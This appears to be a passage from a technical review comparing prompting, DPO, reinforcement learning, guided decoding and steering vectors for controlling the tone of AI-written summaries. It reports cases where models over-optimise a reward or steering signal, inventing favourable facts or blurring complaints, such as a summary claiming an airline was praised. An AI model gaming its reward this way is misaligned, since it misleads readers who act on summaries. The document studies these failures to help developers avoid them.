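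A model trained on filtered summaries learns the filter's errors. If a tone classifier alone chose the summaries, for example, the model will learn to say that broken lifts are working. But the training set is a fixed file, so people can read it and remove such summaries before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own training examples during training, a million in Stiennon's case.

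Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of summaries instead of single good ones. Each update makes the preferred summary in a pair more probable relative to the rejected one.

DPO takes much less work than PPO because it needs neither a reward model nor a value network. It also generates no new text during training, as *Large Language Models* (2026) explains. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025), PPO sometimes collapsed at low numerical precision because the value network fitted badly, so the researchers used full precision, which takes more memory. DPO also outperformed PPO in its inventors' own comparison on summaries of Reddit posts.

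The drawback of DPO is that it learns only from a fixed set of preference pairs. If training makes a new kind of error more likely, nothing penalises that error until somebody collects new pairs that include it. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) also describes DPO as less robust to wrong labels and less effective at exploring varied outputs. If a tone classifier ranks the pairs, the model will learn the classifier's errors. Ranking them for general quality can shift the tone, as Krasitskii's neutral DPO summaries suggest.

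Over-optimisation can occur without a reward model trained on preferences. In *Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a small model learned to summarise recordings by imitating a larger teacher model. It sometimes produced repeated phrases or invented content that the teacher still scored highly. The team then had GPT-4.1 choose between pairs of the small model's own summaries. Training on those choices with DPO reduced the invented content because GPT-4.1 didn't favour the same errors as the teacher.

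### Guiding each word with a classifier

A classifier can also intervene while the summariser writes. At each step, the code multiplies the probability of each candidate word by the classifier's probability that the resulting text is positive, raised to a power w:

new probability ∝ reference probability × (probability of positive)^w

In the job-cuts example, suppose the classifier's probabilities are 0.50 after "cutting", 0.73 after "streamlining" and 0.95 after "growing". With w = 1, the three words' shares become 86%, 13% and 2%. With w = 10, they are 8%, 36% and 56%.

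This is the earlier formula for the ideal policy, with the classifier's log-probability as the reward and β = 1/w. Guided decoding therefore gives much the same control as reinforcement learning and produces the same false summaries at the equivalent setting. The developer can change w for each request, which is useful if sad sources need weaker guidance. The guidance may be less accurate than this example suggests, because the classifier has to score unfinished sentences and most classifiers were trained on finished texts.

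Each summary takes a lot of computation to produce, because scoring 50 candidate words at each of 40 positions requires 2,000 classifier calls, compared with 16 for best-of-16. A toxicity classifier's biases against text that mentions minorities also carry over to the output, as Xu, Pathak and colleagues found with a related method.

### Adding a steering vector

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *steering vector* is a fixed list of numbers that the developer adds to the activations at one layer as the model writes. To build one for positivity, the developer runs positive and negative versions of the same sentences through the model and subtracts the average negative activation from the average positive one. The developer multiplies the vector by a number, λ, to control the strength of its effect.

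In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian tested the method on summaries. They used thirteen Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and three datasets: chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They built each vector for sentiment, toxicity or readability from 100 contrasting pairs, and most tests used 250 sources per setting. The table gives the sentiment results for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on news, on a scale from −1 to 1. The last column appears to be a standard deviation across summaries.

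| Method | Average sentiment | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | −0.08 | 0.5 |
| Prompt that asks for optimism | 0.27 | 0.4 |
| Vector at strength 1 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Vector at strength 2 | 0.79 | 0.1 |

At strength 2, the vector moved the model toward maximum positivity. The average is high and the spread is small, so nearly every article got a very positive summary, whatever the news was.

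Strengths above 2 damaged every model's summaries. The models first invented facts that suited the requested tone, then repeated words associated with it. The damage was less severe in larger models.

A hand check suggests the first stage starts sooner. In 25 news summaries per setting, contradictions of the source rose from 4 without steering to 9 at strength 1.5 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama, and from 1 to 4 for the 8-billion version. The sample is small, but contradictions increased in both models. In one article, Finnair is criticised on social media over its flights in Ukrainian airspace. At strength 1.5, the smaller model's summary begins with the claim that the airline "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers".

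Milder steering can also blur the facts. In a chat summary by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, a man "vents about his toxic work environment". In the version steered at strength 1, he only shares "work frustrations" and "remains engaged and open to solutions". A contradiction check would probably pass the steered version.

Prompting was weaker than steering in small models but matched it in larger ones, and it left the automatic quality scores almost unchanged. The accuracy of the prompted summaries is less certain, because those scores measure fluency, repetition and similarity to a human-written summary, and the hand check for contradictions covered only steering.

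Combining a positive prompt with a steering vector at moderate strength gave the best balance of control and quality. For a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the prompt plus a vector at strength 0.5 moved average sentiment to about 0.5, while the vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to reach the same level. Braun and colleagues also tried switching the vector off at words where the activations were already more positive than the average positive example. This reduced the damage to quality but weakened control. The switch depends on how positive the text is and doesn't account for whether the source supports it.

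The study provides little evidence about removing toxicity, because the models' ordinary summaries contained almost none. One printed example does show a risk of pushing a model hard away from toxicity. Under that pressure, the smallest Llama model described an article about rising household energy bills in terms of positive trends and happy relationships.

A steering vector takes few resources to build and almost none to run, but the developer needs access to the model's activations and has to find a safe steering strength for each model. The method has no reward score to exploit, but it pushes every summary the same way regardless of the source, so it also tends to add good news that the source doesn't contain. Braun and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, other fine-tuning or guided decoding, so their results don't show how steering vectors compare with those methods.

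### Where reinforcement learning helped

*Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues, 2025) makes the best recent case for reinforcement learning. The team trained Google's PaLM 2 to answer questions about controversial topics, such as the drinking age, by describing each side fairly. Four writers produced 300 answers of varying neutrality, and annotators scored each from 0 to 5. The team trained a reward model on all 300 and used the 132 best for supervised fine-tuning. Both the reward model and the policy used low-rank adapters.

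The preprint *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* tested each method on 1,190 new questions, with and without written instructions on how to be neutral. The table combines the preprint's results on familiar and unfamiliar topics.

| Method | Neutral answers, no instructions | Neutral answers, with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.5% | 80.3% |
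| Best of 10 | 55.9% | 86.9% |
| Reinforcement learning from the original model | 49.1% | 83.8% |
| Supervised training on 132 answers | 91.3% | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning from the supervised model | 93.7% | 99.1% |

Reinforcement learning gave neutral answers 99.08% of the time, compared with 97.06% for the strongest alternative. That removes about two thirds of the remaining failures, but the instructions and the 132 examples had already produced most of the improvement. Without supervised training first, reinforcement learning did worse than best-of-10 sampling with the same reward model.

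A prompted Gemini 1.5 model judged neutrality. It agreed with the human labels 95% of the time on the 300 original answers, so its error rate is larger than the two-point gain. The improvement in detail is much larger and therefore more convincing. The share of answers with supporting details rose from 60% to 85%, and the share free of oversimplification rose from 69% to 91%.

The task was answering questions, with no source document to contradict, and none of the three measures checks whether the added details are true. In a summary, a reward that favours supporting detail could train the policy to invent details. Still, Hoffmann and colleagues show that a few hundred careful ratings can be enough for a useful reward model, far fewer than the roughly 2,000 comparisons Gao's models needed.

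*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) found that, when training models to write positive text, extra data for the reward classifier helped more than extra examples for supervised training. This is another reason to consider reinforcement learning when labelled reviews are plentiful and good examples of the desired output are scarce. For summaries, though, those labels don't measure whether the text matches its source.

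### Direct comparisons on summaries

*Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) compares several methods on a task close to preserving tone. The summariser should fairly represent each sentiment, ideology or stance in a set of product reviews or tweets. The main measure is zero if the summary covers all groups equally well, and rises as coverage becomes less even.

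For Llama 3.1 8B, the average fell from 5.14 to 4.80 with a prompt and to 4.72 with DPO. A reinforcement learning method from Lei's work on polarity only lowered it to 5.07, while the team's own variant of DPO lowered it to 4.53. To make training pairs for this variant, the model summarised each set of reviews three times: in full, with a tenth of the reviews from the most over-represented group removed, and with a tenth from the most under-represented group removed. The fairest summary was used as the preferred one and the least fair as the rejected one.

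This result comes from only one reinforcement learning baseline, on one model, run by a team with a competing method. It is a reason to try DPO first, but it doesn't prove that reinforcement learning can't work.

In the same study, prompting seemed to make summaries less factually accurate. A 7-billion-parameter judge model compared the facts in each summary with those in the original model's summary. Prompted summaries lost more often than they won, by 24 percentage points for Llama, 51 for Gemma and 6 for Mistral. DPO summaries won more often than they lost, by 3 to 12 points. Braun's team found almost no loss of quality from prompting, but it used simpler prompts and measured fluency and similarity instead of factual accuracy. A developer should therefore check prompted summaries for false statements as carefully as trained ones.

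*Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (Ri, Deas and McKeown, 2025) tested three ways of getting Llama 3.1 8B to summarise one political side's arguments from a set of articles. These were an ordinary prompt, choosing the best of nine generated summaries, and DPO training on pairs of the model's own summaries. Another language model used coverage and faithfulness to choose the best summaries and rank the pairs. People identified the key points in the articles and the summaries.

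| Method | Key points covered | Summary points that the articles support |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 35% | 64% |
| Best of nine | 41% | 67% |
| DPO on ranked summaries | 44% | 72% |

Having the model criticise and revise its own summary, even up to 18 times, improved coverage but not faithfulness on the automatic measures. Selection did better because the score measured the properties the team wanted, whereas a positivity score would select for something else. Even the best method covered fewer than half of the key points, and the study did not test reinforcement learning.

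*HAEPO* (2025) compared GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with the simpler DPO by having people rate summaries of Reddit posts. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the average rating was 3.9 for GRPO and 3.5 for DPO. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it was 4.0 for GRPO and 3.7 for DPO. GRPO's lead is weak evidence because results varied widely between runs and the two methods learned from different signals.

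Solway (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning without Human Feedback for Last Mile Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama 2 7B to summarise chats and news, once with supervised training and once with PPO. On news, the PPO summaries scored 0.48 on BLEURT, a learned quality measure, against 0.37 for the supervised ones. The supervised model tended to add rambling text after a reasonable first line. Deleting everything after the first line break raised its score to 0.49. A developer should try simple clean-up like this before using reinforcement learning, especially when the problem is length or repetition.

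None of these studies compares reinforcement learning with the simpler methods on positive or non-toxic summaries, so the table below draws partly on evidence from related tasks, and its boundaries are rough. "High" means somebody may act on the summary without reading the source, as a housing officer might with a tenant's complaint. All the training methods and steering vectors require a model that the developer can modify.

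| Model size | Summaries needed | Labels available | Cost of a false statement | Try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters or more | Any number | None | Low | A prompt |
| 8 billion or more | Up to about a million | A few hundred summaries checked against their sources, to test the filters | High | A prompt and several samples, with filters for false statements and missing content, and human review of serious cases |
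| About 1 billion | Any number | 100 contrasting pairs | Low | A prompt with a steering vector at strength 1 or less |
| Any | Millions | A hundred or more approved summaries | Low or high | Supervised training on those summaries |
| Any | Millions | Several thousand comparisons by people who read the source | Low or high | DPO, starting from a supervised model |
| Any | Millions | The same comparisons, and people to label new summaries during training | Low, or high if filters check every summary | Reinforcement learning from a supervised model, if DPO falls short |
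| Any | Any number | Only tone or toxicity labels on single texts | High | A prompt, with the classifier used for measurement and not for selection |
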